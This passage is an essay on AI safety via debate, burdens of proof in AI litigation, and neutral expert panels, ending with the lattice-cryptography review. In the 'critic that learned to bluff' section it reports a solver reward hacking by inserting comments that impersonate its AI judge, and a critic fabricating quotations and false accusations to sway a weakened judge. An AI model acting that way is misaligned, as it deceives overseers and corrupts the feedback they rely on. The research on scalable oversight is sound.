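Debaters can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which each side reveals true facts, one at a time, to a judge who can take in only a limited number. In this model, a dishonest debater can stall by raising a seemingly serious problem that has a good answer but takes longer to answer than to raise. For example, if a developer has time for 20 replies at a hearing, a critic can use them all up by raising five objections that need four replies each, and the judge never hears the developer's main case.

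Some questions give one side an unfair advantage even if nobody stalls. If a claim is true only when every fact on a long list holds, the honest side has to show that they all hold, while the other side only has to avoid helping. The claim that an AI model is safe usually has this form, since one serious failure would refute it.

In other debates, each new argument changes the judge's mind, and whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by changing the order of the arguments. If the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth. A court cannot hold a trial twice to run this test, but a regulator could ask two teams to read the same written submissions in opposite orders.

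### Confusion helps the side that wins by default

An obfuscated argument does not have to persuade the judge of anything. In the 100-step example, the judge ended at 49.2%, almost exactly where they were before checking. The burden of proof then determines who loses if the question stays unresolved.

Suppose a party would win 30% of the time if the judge understood the dispute, and the side with the burden of proof loses 95% of the time when the judge is confused. Confusion raises the party's chances to 95% if the other side has the burden, but cuts them to 5% if the party has it. Even a party that would win 80% of clear disputes gains from confusion when the other side has the burden, because its chances also rise to 95%. A contest therefore favours the side that chooses the hardest question only if that side wins by default, and the side with the burden should look for the easiest question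 it can find.

The outcome also depends on the standard of proof. A judge who took the figure of 49.2% literally would find the argument slightly more likely to be sound than flawed, which is enough to win under the ordinary civil standard, whichever side has the burden of proof. No real judge can measure probabilities that finely. But a regulator who has to be 90% sure that a safety argument is sound would reject this one.

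| | Developer defending a model | Critic attacking it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove safety, as in many approvals | Needs a short or robust argument that the regulator can check | Gains by raising doubts that take a long time to answer |
| Critic must prove danger, as in most lawsuits | Gains by making the safeguards hard to assess | Needs a clear failure that the judge can see |

Suppose a plaintiff claims that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, and the developer answers with a 100-step account of its filters, internal tests and monitoring. The plaintiff's expert believes that something in the account is wrong but has too little access to say what. If the jury cannot decide, the plaintiff loses, whether or not the account is true. If the developer gives the same account to a regulator who requires proof of safety, and the regulator cannot decide either, the application fails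 even if every step is true.

A critic faces the opposite incentives. At an approval hearing, the critic can list twenty unusual ways the model might deceive its testers, each of which would take months of research to rule out. None of them has to be likely. In a lawsuit, the same list would be nearly useless, and the critic would do much better with a record of the model helping someone build a weapon.

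The Anthropic cases fit this pattern. The Department of War switched to a claim that nobody could check. This failed in California, where Judge Lin expected the Department to produce evidence, but succeeded in Washington, where the judges resolved doubts about the risk in the Department's favour. The two cases also involved different statutes, so they are only weak evidence that the burden of proof explains the different outcomes.

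*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes Richard Gaskins's view that the problem goes well beyond such cases. Gaskins thinks skilful advocates use the burden of proof to exploit their opponents' ignorance, arguing in effect that "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". This is a fair description of many disputes, but a court that must reach a decision still needs a burden of proof, because it needs some rule for unresolved questions.

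Economists have mostly considered which side can produce evidence more cheaply. Hay and Spier (1997) argue that assigning the burden of proof well can minimise what the parties spend on gathering evidence. Pesendorfer (2006), in a draft paper, finds that the best rule favours the side for which evidence costs more. Both arguments suggest putting the burden on the developer for facts about the inside of an AI model.

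That would give critics a reason to stall. A decision-maker could limit stalling by requiring a critic to name a specific fault and offer some evidence of it before the developer has to answer. Capping the number of objections would also help, though it might exclude a good one.

### Letting the sceptic answer in probabilities

Computer scientists have tried to solve the problem by changing the rules of debate. They want the rules to have completeness, meaning that an honest debater with the right answer can win, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest debater with the wrong answer cannot. A judge who trusted every long argument that had no visible flaw would give up soundness, and one who rejected every long argument would give up completeness.

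*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids obfuscation by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument may be far too long for an AI model to produce, even if the model's own reasoning is short.

Prover-estimator debate, which its inventors first published in 2025, keeps the narrowing but gives the debaters different jobs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a corrected version. It works as follows:

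1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator does not have to say which of them is false. It gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them.
4. The prover chooses a smaller claim on which the estimator seems to be wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
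5. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a human judge can decide directly.

The prover gains points in proportion to the error if the estimate was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses them in the same proportion if it was wrong in the other direction. In the last round, the rules measure the error against the human judge's answer. In earlier rounds, they measure it against the estimator's own figures for the next set of smaller claims, so an estimator is penalised if its figures are inconsistent.

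In the 100-step example, the estimator can say that each step is 99% likely to be true but that they are certainly not all true. Barnes and Christiano's honest debaters knew this about the arguments they faced but had no way to win with it. Suppose the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.01, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is

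0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover can also earn points at the start if the estimator agrees with the prover's answer, but here the estimator does not. The prover therefore loses if neither side can find the flaw. In legal terms, the side that built the argument has the burden of proof.

This makes things harder for an honest prover, because a dishonest estimator could express a 1% doubt about each of 100 true steps, and those doubts could add up to a complete rejection of the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove completeness only for "stable" arguments. An argument has stability ρ if an error of at most ε in the probability of each smaller claim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, so errors of 1% can overturn the conclusion. The prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim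 correctly. An honest prover with only a fragile argument will probably lose, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept for the sake of safety.

Soundness does not require stability. Whatever a dishonest prover does, some estimator can hold down the prover's average score without needing much more computing power than the prover has. The extra computing power is modest only if the prover splits claims into a few parts at a time, because the amount needed includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find such an estimator another way.

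The guarantee also holds on average over many questions. If the conditions hold, a model trained this way should answer nearly all of them correctly, but the judge may still reward the wrong debater on a particular question. The theory is still developing. Three researchers from outside the original team found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

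### Rejecting fragile arguments

The same three researchers and one of the original inventors describe a simpler procedure in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover splits a claim into smaller ones and commits to an answer on each. If the challenger shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the smaller claims, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks one of them at random, and the debate continues on that one.

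Their example is a dispute about whether most papers in a field support an assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover says that 66 support it. If the prover's conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a mistake, and eleven such picks have about a 96% chance. If the prover instead says that only 50 papers support it, a single mistake would overturn the conclusion, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The challenger can have that argument rejected as too fragile.

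Li and colleagues measure fragility with fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability number ρ. A set of smaller claims is critical if the conclusion would change when the prover was wrong about all of them. The challenger gives every claim a weight so that each critical set has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That smallest sum is ρ. If the prover's conclusion is false, the claims the prover got wrong must form a critical set. A challenger who picks one claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one the prover got wrong.

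For the prover who cites 66 papers, any 17 of them form a critical set. Each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. For the prover who cites 50 papers, each paper is critical alone, so ρ is 50. For the 100-step chain, ρ is 100.

A developer could use the same measure to build a safety case that outsiders can check more easily. Suppose the developer says that three safeguards all work. If the model is safe only when all three work, ρ is 3, and a random check may have only a one-in-three chance of exposing a false claim of safety. If any one safeguard is enough, the model can be unsafe only if all three fail. Then ρ is 1, and checking any one of them would expose a false claim of safety. This assumes the developer is right that one safeguard is enough.

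When the debate goes through several levels of smaller claims, the chance of catching a false answer is the product of the chances at each level. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, one run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64. At that rate, 191 runs would be enough to catch it at least 95% of the time, and each run would end in at most one check by the human judge. If every claim had 99 parts, checking them all would take 970,299 judgements.

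This guarantee is stronger than the earlier one because it holds for each individual question. Whatever the other side does, an honest prover who has a sturdy argument and can answer all the smaller claims always wins, and an honest challenger catches a false answer with at least the stated probability. The challenger needs to know how the conclusion depends on the smaller claims, but not which of them are false.

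Li and colleagues also proved that no other procedure of this kind can do much better. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who asks the judge m questions can tell a true conclusion from a false one with an advantage of at most m / ρ^d. For the 100-step chain and three questions, this limit is 3%, the same figure as before. To be right at least 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, a checker would need at least 90 questions, however good the debaters were.

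The limit applies if the judge can only answer questions one at a time and the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different. It may not apply to other kinds of checking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. But most claims about how an AI model will behave in ordinary use are not mathematical.

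### What courts can borrow

A judge who does not understand the science can still ask an expert how fragile an argument is, meaning how many of its supporting points could be wrong before the conclusion failed, and the opposing expert can dispute the answer. In the procedures above, however, both debaters accept from the start how the smaller claims combine. In a lawsuit, the two sides would probably dispute that too, especially when the evidence is of several kinds.

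Random checks also work in court if the party must first commit to its evidence. A court could order a developer to list every test that its conclusion relies on, then have a neutral expert repeat a few chosen at random. In training, a small chance of catching a lie may be enough because the debaters learn from the average result of thousands of games, but a developer may face only one important trial. If the court has a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim, the penalty must be more than three times the developer's gain from the lie to deter it. If the chance is one in 64, the penalty must be more than 63 times the gain.

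Barnes and Christiano's debaters sometimes used an ambiguous word and later gave it whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy for AI debaters is that the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. Courts cannot copy witnesses, but they often use a similar safeguard, keeping witnesses out of the room while others testify so that they cannot adjust their stories.

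AI debate differs from a lawsuit most in what the two sides know. AI debaters can be copies of the same model with the same information, so if one cannot find a flaw, the other probably cannot either. In a lawsuit against an AI company, the critic may fail to find a flaw because the company has the records. Courts can reduce this gap by ordering the company to disclose them, but the critic then needs the money and expertise to search them.

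Courts also have less freedom to leave a question open. Irving and colleagues would let a debate end with the finding that nobody can yet answer the question, but a court normally has to rule for one side at the end of a trial. A regulator can often put off the decision and require a simpler argument or another test.

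## Experiments on weak judges who hear two opposing sides

Researchers have tested whether lying to a judge is harder than exposing the lie. They give judges questions with known answers and count how often the judges answer correctly. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge and may argue for the wrong answer.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

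In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued in front of the judge, one for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. Both could reveal short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. Judges could question the debaters for as long as they liked but lost points for each extra round. The 19 participants served as both judges and debaters, and included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

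Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although a typical debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants who had to argue for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent would have had reason to quote it. The honest side was partly to blame in 46% of the debates where the judge chose wrongly, because it had failed to use important evidence.

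Debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then used similar stories with AI debaters selected for persuasiveness, and found a clear benefit from debate.

| Experiment | Experts | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
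| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

As the AI debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. More persuasive consultants, who argued without an opponent, made judges less accurate. This suggests that skilled experts are likely to mislead a court mainly when no equally skilled expert answers them.

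These results depend on the certified quotations. Khan and colleagues expected that without them a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and the judge could not find out. An AI judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 92.5% when it could read the whole story. If a judge can understand a document, ordering its disclosure is better than letting two advocates choose extracts from it.

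### When the judge sees everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate still beat consultancy but gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

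Much of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from giving the judge missing facts. If the judge already has them, debaters can help only with the reasoning, and a weak judge may be unable to tell whose reasoning is better. Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. They gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not score well by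 approving everything.

Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected only slightly more correct ones, which is the improvement a safety regulator would most want. A second adviser who only defended its own solution did not give the same benefit.

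Elasky and colleagues found that, in the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to listen to. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, the share in which it did its own checking fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates, where it had begun summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

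This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. But it suggests a risk for courts, since a judge who hears from an opposing expert may feel that someone has already checked the evidence. It also helps explain why debate is least reliable for the judges who need it most, since a judge has to know enough to follow up a criticism.

### A critic that learned to bluff

In these experiments, the researchers told models to debate but did not train them to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added that training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

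One experiment trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. Without an opponent, the solver soon learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

In the debate version, a copy of the same model criticised each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The solver's best accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when it was trained on the true answers. More importantly, its accuracy then held steady instead of falling. This matters because, without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training before the decline began.

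Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. The critic responded by making up quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and adding bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts were much less reliable than the stronger judge's.

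Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for this. The weak judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Replies made no measurable difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, probably because their critics had not been trained to win and seldom invented objections, so there was less to rebut. A right of reply should matter more in litigation, where experts' clients want to win.

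In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long arguments, which the judge tended to favour. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Courts face the same trade-off when they limit the length of written submissions.

The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained it only to do that, but it improved slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. An honest expert witness may likewise understand a flaw and still fail to convince a judge of it.

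### People who start with the wrong belief

Human judges often have an opinion before they hear any argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by AI models or questioned an AI consultant, and then chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

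Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a consultant. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it left people only a little more accurate than random guessing. A significant change in one group but not the other also does not establish that debate works better than consultancy, particularly when the groups differed in accuracy at the start.

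Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual judgments in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion did not improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people, 63% were right after reading the debate and 62% after discussing it. A regulator could easily apply this by having several officials record their conclusions separately before they meet.

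The results for AI judges were mixed. Hearing the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it. Panels made up of copies of this model tended to follow the majority, and judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In seven-member panels that mixed models, minority judges more often gave up wrong answers.

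### Whether a harder question helps the false side

None of these experiments kept the debaters and judges the same while measuring how often the false side won as the disputed point became harder to check. The experiment with a weakened judge comes closest. Weakening the judge made false accusations advantageous, but the experiment varied the judge's ability rather than the difficulty of the question, and the published results do not include a separate win rate for false claims.

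In the 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, AI debaters were generally more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was clearest on questions where the judge could see everything. This is only weak evidence that truth has less of an advantage when the judge cannot check, because the questions where the judge could not see everything also differed in subject and difficulty.

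No experiment tested whether a side gains by choosing the question in dispute. In one version of the 2024 experiment, a debater could argue for the answer it preferred, which is different from changing the question. When the preferred answer was wrong, judges caught the mistake much more often in a debate than in a consultancy.

The critic in the 2026 training experiment sometimes complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, instead of attacking the mathematics. This occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes on a solution but rarely a majority. But the judge was fairly capable and could see that the complaint was minor. A court might not be able to tell a quibble about how a company tested its model from a fatal flaw.

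### Style and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation alone can change a verdict. They wrote AI debates about four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, padding, logical fallacies or heavy repetition of an early point. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2.

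Both sides could use the tactics, so the result does not mean that the tactics favour falsehood. The figure may also be too high for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a tactic, and those who could were less likely than the others to choose that side.

The evidence on the effect of speaking order is mixed. In the detective debates, the false side won 59% of the time when it spoke first and 37% when it spoke second and had the last word. But the order was fixed for each story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because two of the mysteries were harder.

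An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite pattern. An AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models. The debates were about moral dilemmas and other contested questions with no agreed answers, so the experiment could not show whether speaking last helped the false side.

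Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that letting one debater respond to the other within each round made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The last speaker could still have an advantage. If the honest debater speaks last half the time, the advantage helps each side equally often, and average accuracy barely changes. In a real trial the order is usually fixed, so the advantage would always go to the same party.

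### Jurors and complex testimony

Psychologists have studied a related problem with mock jurors. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996) showed people a videotaped trial in which scientists testified for each side about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made a worker ill. They varied how complicated the testimony was and how impressive the expert's credentials were.

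Jurors found the expert with stronger credentials more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but relied mainly on what the expert said when it was simple. Complexity therefore helps the side whose witness has stronger credentials, whether or not that witness is right. In an AI case, that side will often be the developer.

Jurors use other cues too. Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus (2000) found that mock jurors distrusted experts who earned high fees and testified often, especially when the testimony was hard to follow. This distrust is a sensible use of Goldman's evidence about interests, but it could also lead jurors to doubt a sound expert whom many parties want to hire.

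Hearing an opposing expert does not necessarily help jurors tell sound research from flawed research. Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a written criminal trial in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. In some versions a prosecution expert replied, and in some of those the reply explained what was wrong with the research. Jurors who read a reply became more sceptical of expert testimony in general and convicted more often, but they did not get better at judging the quality of the research.

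The reply helped the prosecution even when the defence expert's research was sound. This is the clearest experimental sign that one side can gain by raising doubt without improving the jury's understanding. But the experiment used a short written case, and the mock jurors knew that nobody would go to prison.

### From quiz questions to real disputes

The debate experiments need questions with known answers so that the judges can be scored. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every earlier reader with enough time had agreed. A dispute about whether a new AI model could cause a catastrophe may have no known answer, and both sides may be wrong. A court also can't certify the relevant facts as easily as a quotation. It can confirm that a test log is genuine, but not that the model will behave the same way after release.

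In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates on contested questions, the AI judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suspected that the judge was relying on its existing opinions. One side may also have had better arguments, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart when the questions have no known answer.

The two sides in the experiments were also unusually well matched. Michael and colleagues point out that real litigants differ in skill and money and can keep evidence from each other before a trial.

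The experiments also had no burden of proof. Judges had to pick an answer or say how likely each one was, and neither side won automatically if the judge was unsure. The prediction that confusion helps whichever side wins by default is still untested in debates of this kind.

Even if the best results carried over to real disputes, they might not be good enough for safety decisions. If a regulator reviewed 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them dangerous, and reached the right conclusion 84% of the time, it would clear 16 dangerous systems and 756 safe ones. About 2.1% of the cleared systems would then be dangerous, slightly above the 2% limit that applies if wrongly approving a system is fifty times as bad as wrongly blocking one. At the 57.6% accuracy that people reached after reading debates on unfamiliar science, the share would be about 7.6%.

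Researchers could make these experiments more like real disputes by using questions that nobody can answer yet but that events will soon settle. For example, two experts could argue about whether a model's safeguards will survive a month of attacks, and officials could give their verdicts before the attacks begin. Over many cases, researchers could vary who speaks last, who chooses the issue and who bears the burden of proof. They would still learn little about rare catastrophes this way.

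## Expert panels: breast implants, lattice cryptography and AI

A US federal judge who cannot choose between the parties' experts can appoint one who works for neither side, under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, after hearing the parties' views. Both sides learn the expert's conclusions, and either can question the expert under oath before the trial and cross-examine them during it. Judges seldom use the rule. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges in the early 1990s, only about one in five had ever appointed such an expert. The best-documented case is the litigation over silicone breast implants.

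### One panel for 27,000 lawsuits

Thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, saying the silicone had given them lupus or other diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1992 Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama took charge of the pretrial work in the federal cases, which eventually numbered more than 27,000. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001), in *Neutral Science Panels*, studied what followed for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

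Both sides changed their minds about having a panel, depending on who would run it. A manufacturer suggested one in 1994, but Pointer thought it would cost too much and that the science was changing too fast. By 1996 judges in New York and Oregon were choosing panels of their own. The plaintiffs' lawyers feared that several local panels would lead judges to exclude their experts, so they asked Pointer for a single national one. The manufacturers now objected, but Pointer granted the request in May 1996.

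Pointer left the search to six people: a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist and three doctors. They and their contacts spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months. The six turned down anyone who had studied breast implants, testified about them, taken a public position on them or had significant ties to a manufacturer. Many toxicologists had such ties. One candidate reported no conflicts by telephone, then declined to sign a form saying so and admitted testifying for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee. The four scientists Pointer eventually appointed had all said no at least once. They were Betty Diamond (immunology), Barbara Hulka (epidemiology), Nancy Kerkvliet (toxicology) and Peter Tugwell (rheumatology).

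These selection rules produced a neutral panel, but its members had to learn the research on implants as they went. A company could also easily exploit the rules by giving grants or consulting work to most of the specialists in a small field. This would disqualify all of those specialists, including any who would have criticised the company. An AI developer could do the same unintentionally by funding a lot of research.

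### What the panel was and was not asked

Pointer asked whether existing studies gave a "reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue diseases or immune disorders. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answer.

He told the members to apply the standard of proof used in their own fields. One plaintiffs' lawyer reasonably objected that scientists demand more certainty than a civil court does. If the evidence made it 70% likely that implants caused a disease, a jury should find for the plaintiff, but most scientists would say that nobody had established the link. The choice of standard probably mattered little, because the panel found no evidence that came close to meeting either.

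The panel's question also left out cancer and local injuries such as hardened tissue around the implant. The six people who chose the panel had considered adding a cancer specialist but decided against it. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between breast implants and a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and later evidence tied the disease mainly to implants with a textured surface. The lawsuits were about other diseases, so the panel did not get this wrong. But anyone who remembered only that a science panel had cleared breast implants would have thought its report covered more than it did.

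The parties sent the panel more than 2,000 documents. The members also searched for research themselves but rarely found anything that the parties had not sent at some point. The opposing lawyers had therefore found the evidence on both sides, as Dewatripont and Tirole would expect, and the panel only had to judge it.

In November 1998 the panel reported that it found no scientific basis for the claim that implants cause these diseases. Hulka found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, separately or together. Kerkvliet concluded that silicone did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe in animals. Diamond and Tugwell criticised many of the human studies, some of which had unsuitable comparison groups or relied on unverified symptoms reported by patients. Lawyers for both sides then questioned the four members, first in private and later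 for eight days on video, so that courts across the country could play the testimony to juries.

### An undisclosed $500

During the questioning, the plaintiffs' lawyers learned that one member had raised money from manufacturers for a medical conference unrelated to implants. He had disclosed $5,000 from one company but not $500 from another. He had also accepted $750 for attending a half-day meeting, and a foreign subsidiary of the second company was funding other work by a statistician on his team. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* identified the member as Tugwell and the company as Bristol-Myers Squibb. The company said that the contacts were minimal and proper and concerned arthritis treatments.

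The plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss the whole panel and withdraw its report. He refused the day before the video sessions began. He found that the member's work was unbiased and that the disclosure form was partly to blame, because it told members to report new conflicts to the selection panel, which had since disbanded. He still let the plaintiffs' lawyers cross-examine the member at length about the payments.

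Pointer's decision seems right. The sums were small, most of the contacts came after the report was public, and three other scientists had reached the same conclusion. But the episode made national news and gave the plaintiffs something to attack when they could do little to rebut the science. Their lawyers also argued more broadly that companies now pay for so much research that no neutral scientists are left. Pointer replied that accepting this argument would rule out a large share of the academics best qualified to help.

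### What the panel cost and changed

The panel cost about $940,000. The lawyers who represented its members cost the parties another $1.16 million, and editing the video had cost $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total was about $2.3 million, or $84 for each of the 27,000 lawsuits. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones appointed four advisers for about 70 cases. They finished in four months for $76,000, or more than $1,000 per case. National panels are therefore good value when one answer applies to thousands of cases, as it did for breast implants, a product that hardly changed.

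Hooper and colleagues had trouble measuring the panel's effect because many cases were being settled anyway. The pace of settlements stayed about the same, but Pointer thought claims for disease throughout the body had lost most of their value, so the manufacturers paid less. The videos, which were supposed to be the main product, were still not ready in March 2001. The panel's report influenced the cases mostly by showing both sides what a court would probably decide.

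Later independent reviews, including one by the US Institute of Medicine in 1999, agreed with the panel. Their agreement is reassuring, but it adds less support than it seems to because the reviewers read many of the same studies.

### A panel that did not have to check the proof

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a way of protecting data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found the results. Two cryptographic standards that the US government adopted in 2024, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems of this kind and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than any earlier method, if they are large enough.

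Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of 21 cryptographers. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published versions of its main claims for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs step by step. The group therefore had to work out only what the proofs meant for encryption that people use, not whether they were correct. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a verified proof does not necessarily have the security implications that people attribute to it.

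A made-up example shows why. Suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). The new attack's exponent grows much more slowly, so it is far faster on very large problems. But at n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. The new attack becomes faster only when n passes about 6,400. A proof that the new attack is faster for large enough n can therefore be correct and still make no difference to anyone using n = 256.

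CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the real attack. Breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks need, and those are already impractical. The new attack also gains its advantage as the components get bigger, but the standards become more secure by adding components of a fixed size, 256.

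The cryptographers made this estimate themselves, with help from AI models, and Lean did not check it. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were a trillion times too high, because 2^1000 would fall only to about 2^960. Li and colleagues' rules for debate favour this kind of sturdy argument.

The group expected others to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and make their systems easy to change. NIST (2026), the agency that wrote the standards, issued a statement on 3 December. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the agency said it had reviewed Anthropic's research and remained confident in the standards, and it promised a faster timetable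 for retiring older encryption but gave no dates.

Pointer's selection panel would have rejected many of these cryptographers. Several have spent their careers studying lattices, and one, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reported that others have ties to the cryptocurrency industry. The group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).

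These weaknesses mattered less than they would have in the implant case because the papers were public and any cryptographer could redo the estimate. Researchers at the internet company Cloudflare published their own analysis a day later and concluded that the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond any that exists, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

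### Evidence that anyone can check

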